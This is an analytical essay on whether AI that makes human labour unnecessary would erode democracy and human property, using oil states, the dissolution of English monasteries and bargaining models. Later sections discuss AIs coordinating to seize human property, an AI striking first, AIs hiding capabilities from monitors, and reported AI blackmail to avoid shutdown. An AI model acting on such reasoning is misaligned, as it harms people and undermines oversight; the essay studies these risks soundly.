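Evidence is mixed on whether fear of revolution led to Britain's Reform Act of 1832. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots by farm labourers and found that pro-reform candidates did better in the 1831 election in constituencies near the riots. The riots could explain about half of the rise in pro-reform seats. But the bill had already survived a crucial vote in the House of Commons, by 302 to 301, a month before that election. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck conclude that petitions and peaceful meetings did more to win that vote than fear of revolution. Some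 members also supported the bill because their counties would gain seats. The Act did not give the vote to the labourers who had rioted.

### Soldiers, workers, ideas and parties

Governments also needed soldiers. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), which covers thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000, attributes the mass armies of the nineteenth century to railways, which could move and supply them. Men who had to risk their lives could demand something in return. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, in *Martial Origins of Democracy*, found that conscription made governments more likely to extend the vote, but only during wars, when they had mobilised their conscripts.

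Industry needed workers who could read and calculate, which gave factory owners a reason to accept tax-funded schools and the voters who wanted them. But von Knebel (2026) points out in *Tearing at the Seams?* that schooling took decades to bring benefits, and each owner got only a small share of them. Von Knebel also doubts Acemoglu and Robinson's view that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not especially democratic. This is weak evidence against their view, since a general strike may frighten a government more than privately owned rifles.

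Another explanation is that elites came to believe it was unjust to exclude most people from voting. Acemoglu and Robinson object that educated Europeans everywhere had read Rousseau and Paine by the early nineteenth century, yet Germany and Sweden became democratic much later than France and Britain. They accept that changing values mattered more for women's suffrage, which had less effect on taxes on the rich.

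Politicians may also extend the vote to win the support of new voters. In 1867, Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed a wider reform than the Liberal bill they had just defeated. But it enlarged the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns and by only 45 per cent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong, and the Conservatives lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson think both parties saw reform as unavoidable and competed over its terms.

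*Conquered or Granted?* (2009), which uses worldwide data, supports the view that the poorer classes fought their way into politics. But the political scientist Daniel Treisman reviewed all democratisations since 1800 and found that deliberate choices by rulers, whatever their motives, could help explain at most about a third of them. In the rest, rulers were trying to keep power and lost it through their own mistakes. If Treisman is right, AI could also threaten democracy by helping autocrats make fewer mistakes.

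### Does oil hinder democracy?

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing its people. The resource curse is the tendency of countries rich in such resources to have slower growth, more poverty or less democracy than similar countries without them. Researchers disagree about whether this tendency exists.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that among 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, those that earned more from oil exports relative to the size of their economies tended to have less democratic governments, even after he allowed for income and other differences. The pattern held outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for non-mineral commodities. Ross suggested that oil money lets a government keep taxes low, hand out favours and pay for more police, and that growth based on oil does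 less to create the educated, urban workforce that tends to demand a say in government.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil states may already have differed from other countries before they found oil. Saudi Arabia, for instance, was already an absolute monarchy when drillers struck oil there in 1938. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and asked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil or minerals. They also compared resource-rich countries with others in the same region, because oil might keep an autocracy in place without making it harsher. They found no sign that resources led to autocracy, and in many of their tests resources were associated with more democracy.

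Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect began only in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, and governments gained far more once they nationalised the industry. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely after that change. If they are right, who receives the money matters a great deal. AI profits that went to a government, or to a few companies close to it, could do more harm to democracy than the same profits spread among millions of shareholders.

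### Equatorial Guinea, Oman and Norway

Oil states also differ greatly from one another in how they treat their people. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor around 1970, each was ruled by one autocrat for decades, and each earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014.

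| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births | 1971 | 2010 | Regional average, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 | 32 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 | 89 |

The comparison is a little unfair to Equatorial Guinea, which began large-scale oil production only in the 1990s, decades after Oman. But by 2010 the country had enjoyed years of high income, and most of its people were still very poor. President Teodoro Obiang's small circle controlled the money. The regime was brutal to its opponents, but it did not need to conquer anyone to get the oil, and it did not need most people's work to sell it. Jones's argument predicts that the strong will not destroy the weak. Equatorial Guinea is consistent with that prediction, so the prediction can hold even where most people remain very poor.

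Eibl and Hertog think rulers in oil states pay for welfare mainly when they fear revolt. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, during a rebellion in the south, and rapidly expanded public services. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, these rulers chose to give people benefits instead of the vote.

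Some writing on AI leaves out this difference. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is closer to the truth for Venezuela, whose economy collapsed in the 2010s, but wrong for the other two. The World Bank classes both as high-income economies, with annual output per head of more than $30,000 in Saudi Arabia and about $20,000 in Oman. Averages can hide poverty, as they did in Equatorial Guinea, but Oman could hardly have reduced child deaths to 9 per 1,000 if most families lacked food and basic medical care. Both countries have poor people, many of them migrant workers without citizenship. Most Saudi and Omani citizens do lack a way to remove their rulers.

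Norway's people have both the oil money and the vote. The state has saved its oil income in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. When Norway discovered oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a free press. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

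### If machines paid the taxes

In 2021, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, predicted that democracy would probably recede within the next several centuries. Nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and democracy has been spreading for only about two hundred. Garfinkel also drew on Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that landowners feared democracy because voters could divide up their estates. Industrialists had less to fear from voters, because a factory is harder to divide and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. They had more to fear from strikes and urban crowds. Automation could reverse both changes. Strikes would lose their force if machines did the work, and so would protests if machines could suppress them. Voters who lived on welfare might demand much heavier taxes on the owners.

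One reader objected that Garfinkel had not counted how many two-century trends reversed and how many lasted. Garfinkel agreed that a database of such trends would be useful. The essay mentions Christianity and Islam, which have been spreading for well over a thousand years. The economic part of the argument doesn't depend on such a count, but it holds only if fear and need were important causes of democracy, which Treisman's findings put in doubt.

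Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the organisation's hold on power. Suppose a year of school costs a government $10,000 and raises a child's lifetime earnings by $50,000. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the government eventually gets back $15,000. If competition from AI cut the gain in earnings to $5,000, it would get back only $1,500. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to pay for them.

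Governments are far from this point. According to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, taxes on employment provided just over 67 per cent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 per cent in Britain. Drago and Laine suggest watching for rich countries' revenues to start to resemble those of oil states. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil.

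They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil states need people to serve as soldiers and officials, and have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could do those jobs too, and it would not run out.

Oman seems to be a counterexample, since its ruler looked after people whose taxes he did not need. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who pays people to prevent a revolt can stop once the threat is gone, and that surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless. This reply is convincing for an autocracy, and it fits the earlier model, in which handouts continue only while the threat of revolt keeps returning. Von Knebel is less sure that such rulers would stop paying, because autocracies that provided basic services would also have popular support and so might be the most stable kind.

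Critics also say that economic pressures are weak and slow, and that people are more likely to lose control through a coup or mass propaganda. Defenders of the argument answer that competition works faster when technology changes quickly, and that leaders can act on an incentive as soon as they foresee it. They add that coups become easier once the economy no longer needs most people, because a general who seizes power today has to worry about a strike.

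### Losing influence without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from governments to the economy and culture. People influence all three deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, but also simply because all three depend on them. A government that wants to shoot protesters needs soldiers who will do it, and soldiers may refuse because they have relatives in the crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

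If AI replaced people in these roles, they could lose influence even if no AI tried to take it. Companies and ministries would hand decisions to AI because it made them better or more cheaply, and those that refused would fall behind their rivals. People might be well off for a time while their share of total income shrank, as workers' share does in Restrepo's model. But other buyers could then outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of share relative disempowerment, which becomes absolute if people can no longer afford what they need.

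Governments could respond by taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer need tax revenue from them. They think this would make control of the government matter even more, but they do not conclude that governments should avoid redistribution.

The argument does not easily explain why voters would let this happen. They would still have the legal power to tax and regulate AI, and many would see their jobs disappearing. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. But many governments eventually restricted tobacco, and deaths from smoking did not reduce anyone's right to vote. Workers have already won some limits on automation. Dorrell reports that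 American dockworkers went on strike and secured protection against fully automated equipment, and that Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI in scripts after striking for nearly five months. Those strikes worked because employers still needed the strikers, so similar protections may be much harder to win once employers need workers less.

Rights also would not necessarily disappear as soon as people were no longer needed. In the late twentieth century, precision weapons made mass armies less useful. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, but neither country took the vote away from men it no longer needed as soldiers. Norway has remained democratic through more than fifty years of oil wealth. Drago and Laine warn that few countries have institutions as good as Norway's. However, several of the countries likely to earn most from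 AI are established democracies, so they would start from a better position than most oil states did.

However, Britain and the United States still needed their former conscripts as workers and taxpayers, and Norway gets only about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil. Norwegian governments have also always needed human police and officials, who could refuse to enforce an order to cancel an election. Every democracy so far has needed its citizens in at least one of these roles, so we cannot estimate from history how long a democracy would last if it did not.

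## Owners without force: the English monasteries and people who live on property

Citizens whom no government or employer needed would have to live on what they owned and what others gave them. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett, who is optimistic about trade with AIs, guesses that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare and charity. But as Dwarkesh argues in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, people's whole stake in the future would then depend on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving.

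The closest precedents are owners who could not defend themselves and whose work the stronger side did not want. The monks and nuns of sixteenth-century England nearly fit this description.

### Henry VIII and the monasteries

*The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2015) counts around 825 religious houses in England and Wales in 1530. Together with cathedrals and parish churches, they owned about a third of the land. The houses alone probably held about a quarter of the country's landed wealth, though they had only about 12,000 members. Much of this wealth came from medieval landowners who wanted monks to pray for their souls.

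In 1534 Parliament made Henry VIII head of the English Church in place of the Pope, which removed the only outside authority that might have protected the monasteries. Henry needed money, and the next year royal commissioners recorded the income of all church property so that he could tax it at 10 per cent. Their survey, the *Valor Ecclesiasticus*, also showed the government what it could seize. Thomas Cromwell, Henry's chief minister, then sent other commissioners to look for sexual misconduct and superstition in the monasteries, and they exaggerated much of what they found.

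In 1536, Parliament gave Henry the religious houses with incomes below £200 a year, on the grounds that monks in small houses lived sinfully. The limit covered up to 419 houses, but many offered to pay to stay open, and the government closed only 243 at this stage. Parliament praised the larger houses in the same Act, and monks who wished to continue could move to them. Around thirty heads of large houses sat in the House of Lords but did not stop the Act.

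The closures helped set off a rising in Lincolnshire and then a much larger one across the north, the Pilgrimage of Grace. Perhaps 30,000 rebels faced a far smaller royal army. Henry's commander offered them a pardon and a parliament to hear their complaints, so they went home. Henry never called that parliament, and after new outbreaks in early 1537 his officials executed about 200 people. The rebels faced the same commitment problem as Cortés's allies, because once they gave up their army they had no way to make Henry keep the promise.

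Henry then went after the large houses. Under the treason laws, the Crown could take a whole monastery if its abbot was a traitor, so frightened abbots began to surrender their houses in return for pensions. In the 1539 Act, reproduced in Ramsey Abbey's *Act for the Dissolution of the Greater Monasteries*, Parliament recorded that the abbots had done so "without constraint, coaction, or compulsion". That autumn, the government executed the abbots of Reading, Colchester and Glastonbury. According to Catholic Herald's *The Dissolution of the Monasteries*, a review of a history by James Clark, only a tiny minority of the 850 heads of houses openly rejected Henry's authority over the Church. By the spring of 1540, the monasteries were gone.

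### Why the monks lost their land but mostly lived

A legal title is useful only if courts and officials will enforce it. In England, they answered to the king and Parliament, who changed the law. The government also limited whom it hurt by letting tenants keep their leases and laymen keep the incomes that the monasteries had paid them for holding offices. Nobles and gentry then bought much of the monasteries' land. When Mary I, a Catholic, restored the Pope's authority in the 1550s, Parliament made sure that the buyers kept the land.

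Most monks lived because Henry wanted their property and had little to gain from their deaths. Tenants and labourers already did most of the farming, so the estates could go on producing rent without the monks. The Crown gave monks pensions, typically about £5 a year, which was roughly a skilled worker's wage. Nuns got about £3 and friars got no pension. EBSCO's *Henry VIII Dissolves the Monasteries* puts the Crown's gain at some £140,000 a year, and pensions at first took roughly a third of that. The expense was reasonable because the pensions let the Crown avoid hundreds of separate fights.

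The cost of the pensions also fell over time. British History Online's *The suppression* describes how the monks of St Bartholomew's in London would lose their pensions if the king gave them a post in the Church. Other pensions ended when the pensioner died, and monks had no lawful children to inherit a claim. If a superintelligence took people's property and chose to support them, the expense would last longer, because people would go on having children. Henry's officials also had reasons to be generous that a misaligned AI would not have, since they had relatives and friends in the monasteries and shared most of the monks' religion.

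### Pensioners and aristocrats

Retired people are a more hopeful precedent. About a fifth of Britain's population is over 65, and older people are more likely to vote than younger ones. Since 2011, British governments have promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of price inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5 per cent. Workers also have reasons to back the pension. Without it, many would have to support their parents, and nearly all expect to grow old, so a cut would reduce their own future income.

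These protections have limits. Greek governments cut pensions repeatedly during the debt crisis that began in 2009, even though pensioners could vote. The main difficulty with the comparison is that an AI would have no human parents and would not expect to become human.

The British aristocracy depended less on other people's sympathy. In the 1870s, some 7,000 people owned about four-fifths of the land in Britain and Ireland, and they dominated Parliament. But farming's share of British national income fell from about a third in 1801 to less than a tenth in 1901, and cheap imported grain cut rents. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Rob Wiblin that the aristocracy largely missed out on the new industrial wealth and, as far as he understood, became slightly poorer while the country grew much richer. Some families did very well because they owned coal or urban land.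 Heavy inheritance taxes later forced many others to sell estates, but nobody seized aristocratic land as Henry had seized the monasteries'. The writer Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30 per cent of England.

Factory owners had little reason to attack landowners' titles, because the same law protected their factories and many of them hoped to buy estates. Land also mattered less to them as industry grew. Duvenaud thinks the machine economy might leave people alone in the same way for a long time, and that the danger would come when it had grown enough to make land or energy scarce again. People would then own something the machines needed, as the monks had owned something Henry needed.

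*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a similar path. If AIs come to control their own income but respect human property, people and AIs could both build up wealth while the human share shrinks towards zero. Suppose people start with 99 per cent of all property, and all property earns 10 per cent a year. AIs reinvest everything they earn, while people spend most of their income and reinvest enough for their wealth to grow by 2 per cent a year.

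| Years | Human property (starts at 99) | AI property (starts at 1) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 50 | 266 | 117 | 69% |
| 100 | 717 | 13,781 | 5% |

After a century, people are seven times richer but own only a twentieth of the total. Growiec and colleagues warn that the two economies might then come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and that a capable enough AI might disregard human property rights and take everything. Their paper compares ways to share the gains from AI, such as giving everyone a stake in the machines, but they accept that none of these policies would matter after such a takeover.

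### Land reform in Japan and seizure in Russia

Guive Assadi's argument about AIs rests heavily on the damage that expropriation does, and he points to Russia after the 1917 revolution. The Bolsheviks took over nearly all the country's land and factories and tried to move towards abolishing money. In episode 48 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk, Assadi says that industrial output then fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent and urban wages by about two thirds. These figures overstate the effect of the seizures, because Russia was also fighting a civil war and had already lost much of its economy in the First World War. But few people will invest in a farm or workshop that the government may take next year.

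Japan's land reform after the Second World War had a very different result. Under pressure from the American occupation, Japan passed a law in 1946 that forced absentee landlords to sell all their farmland to the government. Landlords who lived nearby could keep only about one hectare of rented land in most of the country. The government bought roughly 1.9 million hectares and resold most of it to the tenants. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from 46 per cent to about 10 per cent by 1950. The government paid landlords fixed prices, largely in bonds. Wholesale prices rose more than tenfold between 1946 and 1949, so the landlords ended up with very little. In 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the prices.

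Japanese farming did not collapse after the land reform, and the country soon began two decades of very fast growth. Owners of factories and shops could see that the reform applied to rented farmland and that they were unlikely to be next. In England, similarly, Heldring and colleagues found that parishes where monasteries had owned property later had higher wheat yields and more industrial workers. They attribute this mainly to the land becoming easier to buy, sell and use efficiently, though they cannot fully rule out other differences between the parishes. Taking property from owners who do little with it need not ruin an economy, provided that everyone else still feels their own property is safe.

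Some landowners have been killed as well as dispossessed. In China's land reform of the late 1940s and early 1950s, the Communist Party encouraged peasants to denounce and beat landlords, and the campaign killed at least several hundred thousand people.

### Would AIs agree to take people's property?

The dispute between Barnett and his critics is largely about whether AIs would feel as safe as Japan's factory owners did. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI, replied to Barnett that if AIs produced everything while people lived on property and taxes, the AIs would all gain by switching to a system that left people out. The only obstacle would be getting enough AIs to agree to switch and to trust one another to go through with it, which Dai did not think would be very hard for superintelligences.

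Barnett's main answer is that AIs would fear the precedent. If a society let people take everything Jeff Bezos owns, other owners would ask what protected them. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, makes the same argument about Alaska, whose private and state property he values at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution and take it, but he thinks they refrain mainly because this would damage everyone's confidence in property.

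A small calculation shows how strong this fear would have to be. Suppose people own a fraction h of all property, and AIs would divide it among themselves in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's wealth would then grow by a factor of 1/(1 − h). Suppose also that the precedent adds a probability p that the AI will later lose everything. On average, an AI gains from the seizure only if

(1 − p) / (1 − h) > 1, which means p < h

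If people own half of everything, AIs gain by seizing it unless the added risk is at least 50 per cent. If people own only 5 per cent, an added risk of 5 per cent is enough to deter AIs. AIs would therefore have less reason to target people once the AI economy had outgrown them, as long as people's land was no more valuable to AIs than to its owners. If AIs could use the land far better, they would accept a higher risk to get it.

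The main question is how large p would be. In 1547, the English Parliament seized the endowments of chantries, foundations that paid priests to pray for the dead. Other religious bodies were therefore right to fear being next, and the heads of the large monasteries should have feared it in 1536. Lay landowners had much less to fear. Seizing property frightens owners who resemble the victims, so AIs could reduce p by drawing a clear line between the owners they take from and the rest.

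Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested drawing one such line at useful work, so that AIs could keep their property while people, who did none, could lose theirs. Assadi replied that today's useful AI will one day be obsolete and, like people, have savings but no useful work, so it would not want a rule that the useless lose everything. This gives AIs something like a worker's interest in pensions. The argument depends on AI progress continuing and on older AIs remaining separate owners. An AI that could upgrade itself indefinitely might never expect to be obsolete, though Assadi asks why people could not be upgraded too.

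Barnett doubts that the line would fall between humans and AIs. More intelligent AIs cost more to run, so he expects most AIs to be only as intelligent as their jobs require, with some at about the human level. People would then not stand out as the least capable owners, and AIs might find it more natural to divide workers from property owners. That division would do little to protect people who lived entirely on property. Biology would also distinguish people from every AI more clearly than religion distinguished monks from other Englishmen. Mixed ownership might help, since seizing people's shares in a company could damage AIs that owned the rest. But Henry's government took the monks' estates while leaving their tenants' rights intact.

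Barnett argued that coordination is hard and might become harder in a world with quadrillions of AIs. Assadi adds that even rational parties can fail to agree when they hide information from one another or cannot commit to a deal. Dai objected to Barnett's argument that AIs might learn to align less intelligent AIs with themselves, which would produce large groups that acted almost as one. Dai also argued that once technology had stopped advancing, AIs could probably foresee whether taking people's property would ever cause them trouble. To take that property, AIs would only need to agree on one seizure and on who would be exempt.

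Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI can take everything by itself. He also thinks expropriation is more likely if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs meets human society suddenly, as British settlers met the Aboriginal people of Tasmania around 1800. The settlers shared no legal system with the Aboriginal people and took the whole island. He expects AIs that develop gradually and own property under existing law to have more reason to preserve that law.

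Barnett also points to the protection of laws descended from today's, which he expects AIs to enforce on one another. But a group can lose its rights under a legal system that survives, as the monks did. Parliament and many of the courts continued through the dissolution, and English property law still protected the people who had bought the land.

### Votes, numbers and shared expectations

Pensioners' most obvious protection is the vote. People would keep it at first and could use it to tax AI companies and defend their own savings, but only while officials and armed forces carried out the results. If AIs replaced those officials, elections would protect people only if the AIs obeyed the results. If AIs could also vote, a company might create enough of them within hours to outnumber a country's citizens.

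The northern rebels of 1536 benefited from their numbers until they went home, and pensioners benefit from theirs at every election. But the world's 8 billion or so people would be a tiny minority among Barnett's quadrillions of AIs. Being outnumbered can also hurt owners, as it did in Japan, where tenants and small farmers far outnumbered large landlords.

Shared expectations could last longer, because they do not require people to be strong or numerous. AIs that expected to become obsolete, or to need others to respect their savings, would have a selfish reason to leave human owners alone. But people would depend on the AIs continuing to see them as fellow owners, and could do little if the AIs stopped.

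## How a superintelligence would differ from any human power

Any two human groups have a great deal in common, however unequal they are. Henry VIII and the monks whose land he took ate the same food, caught the same diseases and believed in the same God. A superintelligence might have little in common with people. Some of the features humans share have protected weaker groups and others have got them killed, so human history could make the danger from AI look either smaller or larger than it is.

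### What human rivals have in common

People everywhere need food, water and air. A superintelligence would need electricity, chips and cooling, so it might have no use for crops and could put its machines in deserts or in space. It would then have less to fight people over than a human conqueror would. But conquerors who drink from the same rivers as the people they conquer have a reason not to poison those rivers. Goldstein (2025) points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that biological and chemical weapons may have no effect on AIs. An AI could use them without fearing the same in return, so its different needs would be dangerous to people if it wanted anything on Earth.

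Most people feel some sympathy for others, even enemies, and soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds. A misaligned AI might feel no sympathy, but it might also lack the hatred behind atrocities such as the Holocaust. An AI with neither would be more likely than people to do harm when it had something to gain, and less likely otherwise.

Human conquerors multiply slowly. Settlers needed generations to fill North America, and a few hundred Spaniards could not run Mexico without its people. An AI could copy itself as fast as it could get hardware, so people would have much less time to respond or to make themselves useful to it.

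Fast copying also affects which kinds of AI become common. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, supposes that AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. If AIs that care about people give up 10 per cent of their resources to them and uncaring AIs give up nothing, the uncaring ones spread unless monitors take more than 10 per cent of their resources on average. If monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs and confiscate 30 per cent of what each of those owns, they take 15 per cent on average, which is enough. If they catch only a fifth, they take 6 per cent, and the uncaring AIs spread.

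If AIs did the monitoring themselves, even the more successful monitors would fail once uncaring AIs made up more than a third of the population, because uncaring AIs would not report one another. Companies now decide which models to copy and can retire one that behaves badly, which Mohseni counts as a sanction.

The gaps in ability between human groups have often been small enough for the weaker side to catch up by learning. The peoples of the Plains adopted horses and guns, and Japan went from having no modern warships to building its own. People might never catch up with a superintelligence that kept improving, which would lower C, the cost of force in the seize-or-trade test. But greater ability also makes it easier for the AI to leave people alone, for instance by finding energy where nobody lives. A wide gap is therefore most dangerous when the AI wants the land or materials that people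 are using.

Human rulers also depend on officials and soldiers who can refuse to obey. An AI that ran its own machines would not need them, so people would lose one of their main protections against tyranny. One small benefit is that an AI nobody could overthrow would have no reason to fear a revolt, and that fear has often led rulers to kill people.

### Differences in people's favour

The Aztecs had no influence over how Cortés grew up. AI companies, by contrast, train their systems on human writing and then try to give them particular values. If they succeed, the AI will not be misaligned, and people will not have to rely on its self-interest. Training on human writing should at least teach an AI in detail what people care about, but it could understand this without caring about them, as a good con artist does.

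Training an AI may not be enough to keep control of it. The Ayyubid sultans trained the soldiers who overthrew them. AI companies can test and retrain their systems far more thoroughly than a sultan could, but their control is imperfect. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an AI's goals as the product of several stages of training, instructions and memories that no human fully controls or observes. It also cites experiments in which AIs attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

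AIs also start out inside human legal systems, which Assadi expects to help if AIs become powerful gradually. But the law currently treats AIs as property, so they have no standing in court.

### Why people do not trade with ants

People and AIs can talk to each other, an advantage that many weaker species lack. Sceptics about trade with a superintelligence, such as Lermen, often say that people do not trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) replies in *We don't trade with ants* that ants could do a lot of useful work, and that people don't hire them because ants and people can't communicate.

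One of Grace's examples is using ants to clean a cafeteria floor. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar. Grace raises the wage to $5 to attract them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram animal in about three weeks, or roughly 70 grams a day, and the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria might weigh 50 grams. The ants could clean it for about $5 a day, compared with about $35 an hour for a human cleaner. These figures are guesses, and customers might object to the ants. But Grace thinks ants would have a bigger advantage in places people can hardly reach, such as the insides of pipes.

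People can't get ants to work for them by force, because killing the ants would yield only some dirt and a few crumbs. They would need a way to make the ants an offer. Even a simple deal, in which the ants left the house in return for a plate of honey in the garden, would benefit both sides. A superintelligence could make people such offers in their own languages, so it would not face the communication barrier that keeps people from trading with ants.

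Grace concedes that people may one day have less to offer AI than ants could offer people if ants could talk. Ants can do things that people can't, but AI may eventually do everything that people can. Mohseni gives a biological example of a partner being lost once it was unnecessary. Most complex cells contain mitochondria, which help supply their energy, but the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its own after acquiring a chemical pathway that made them dispensable.

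People with no useful skills could still offer to get out of the way, but a selfish AI would give them no more in return than the resources it would need to remove them.

### How much people could bargain for

Matthew Barnett expects people and AIs with conflicting goals to reach a settlement. Assuming that AI transforms the world this century, he has put the chance that a misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5 per cent. He also thinks people will very likely trade at some point with AIs that do not share their exact values.

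One critic accepts that a settlement is likely, but argues that if the AI could defeat people, they could bargain for no more than what it would lose by removing them, including from any damage they could do. Barnett has suggested that people might be well off with a very small share of all resources. The critic doubts that 0.01 per cent of what is available today would be enough, and argues that housing everyone at the density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, would take over 5 per cent of the world's land.

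That land figure is slightly too high. At Bangladesh's density, 8.2 billion people would need 6.3 million square kilometres, which is 4.2 per cent of the Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land, or 4.7 per cent excluding Antarctica. That area would include farms as well as housing, as Bangladesh's does, and Bangladesh grows most of its own rice. But farming now takes up about a third of all land, so most people would have to eat much less meat.

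If an AI valued all land equally, people could bargain for 4 per cent of it only if the AI would lose more than 4 per cent of the land's total value by removing them. The critic thinks it would lose far less, and doubts that even all the world's nuclear weapons could do enough damage to an AI whose machines were widely spread. But the AI could settle people on the land it valued least, so it would give up less by keeping them. An AI that planned to expand into space might eventually care little about a few per cent of one planet. It would probably care more at first, when it had only Earth's energy and materials.

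Mohseni's model contains the same limit, but allows for people's usefulness as well. Let x be the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. D is the share of its output that the AI would lose without people's help, and H is the share it would lose in a conflict with them. An AI that does not care about people will leave them that well off only if

x < D + H

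Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in people's hands, so that people need only 20 per cent of them to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI would lose 15 per cent of its output without human help and another 10 per cent in a conflict, it has reason to give up as much as 25 per cent, and people can bargain for what they need. If better robots cut the loss from doing without human help to 5 per cent, that limit falls to 15 per cent, and people will end up worse off than before AI even if both sides keep the peace.

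Economic growth can help, since people would need only 2 per cent if resources became fifty times as productive. But growth also makes people's threats less serious. Losing machines worth 10 would matter a lot to an AI that owned 100, but hardly at all to one that owned 10,000. Once D and H are both close to zero, an uncaring AI will take even a small share if it has a use for it. Mohseni accepts that people would keep what they had if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching it.

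### Why rational parties go to war

A settlement also requires that nothing stop the two sides from agreeing. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states fight when a deal would spare both of them the losses of war. His two main explanations were private information and an inability to commit to a deal. He gave less weight to a third, that the two sides want something they cannot divide. Barnett sees no good reason to expect any of these problems between people and AIs.

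Private information can leave both sides too confident to settle, as in the model of land disputes between tribes and settlers. Each side also has a reason to bluff about its strength. Goldstein thinks such misjudgements are especially likely with AIs because people and AIs have never fought a war, an AI's test scores do not translate into odds of victory, and people may assume they can always switch an AI off.

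A much stronger AI could correct mistakes about its strength by showing what it can do, but it might prefer not to. In one part of Mohseni's model, people halt any AI they know to be highly capable. If hiding abilities takes little effort and is hard to detect, all the highly capable AIs do it, including those that care about people. Private information would matter most while the outcome of a war was in doubt, because a superintelligence that was certain to win would have little to learn about the odds.

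An AI that keeps growing stronger would find it harder to commit to a deal, because it cannot bind its future self to the terms it accepts today. Suppose people and an AI are dividing an income of 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. People have a 70 per cent chance of winning now, so they can expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 a year from war. If they wait a year, the AI will have a 95 per cent chance of winning and can expect 0.95 × 80 = 76 a year from war, so it would refuse any deal that left people more than 24.

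| Choice | People's income over ten years |
|---|---|
| War now | 560 |
| Peace, with people getting everything in the first year | 100 + 9 × 24 = 316 |
| Peace, with a binding promise of 60 a year | 600 |

The AI would also prefer the binding promise to war, since it would get 40 a year instead of the 24 it can expect from fighting now. But nobody could hold it to the promise once it was stronger. So people would do better to attack at once, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first.

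Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of striking before a rival grows stronger. Human powers usually take years or decades to overtake their rivals, but an AI that helped to improve itself might do so much faster. Fearon argued that rational parties may be able to keep bargaining while power shifts gradually, so sudden jumps are especially dangerous.

People and an AI might agree to build a device that would destroy resources the AI needed if the AI broke the agreement. Mohseni thinks such commitments are most likely to work if the parties make them while people still have leverage. A stronger AI would bargain for weaker terms and might find a way around them.

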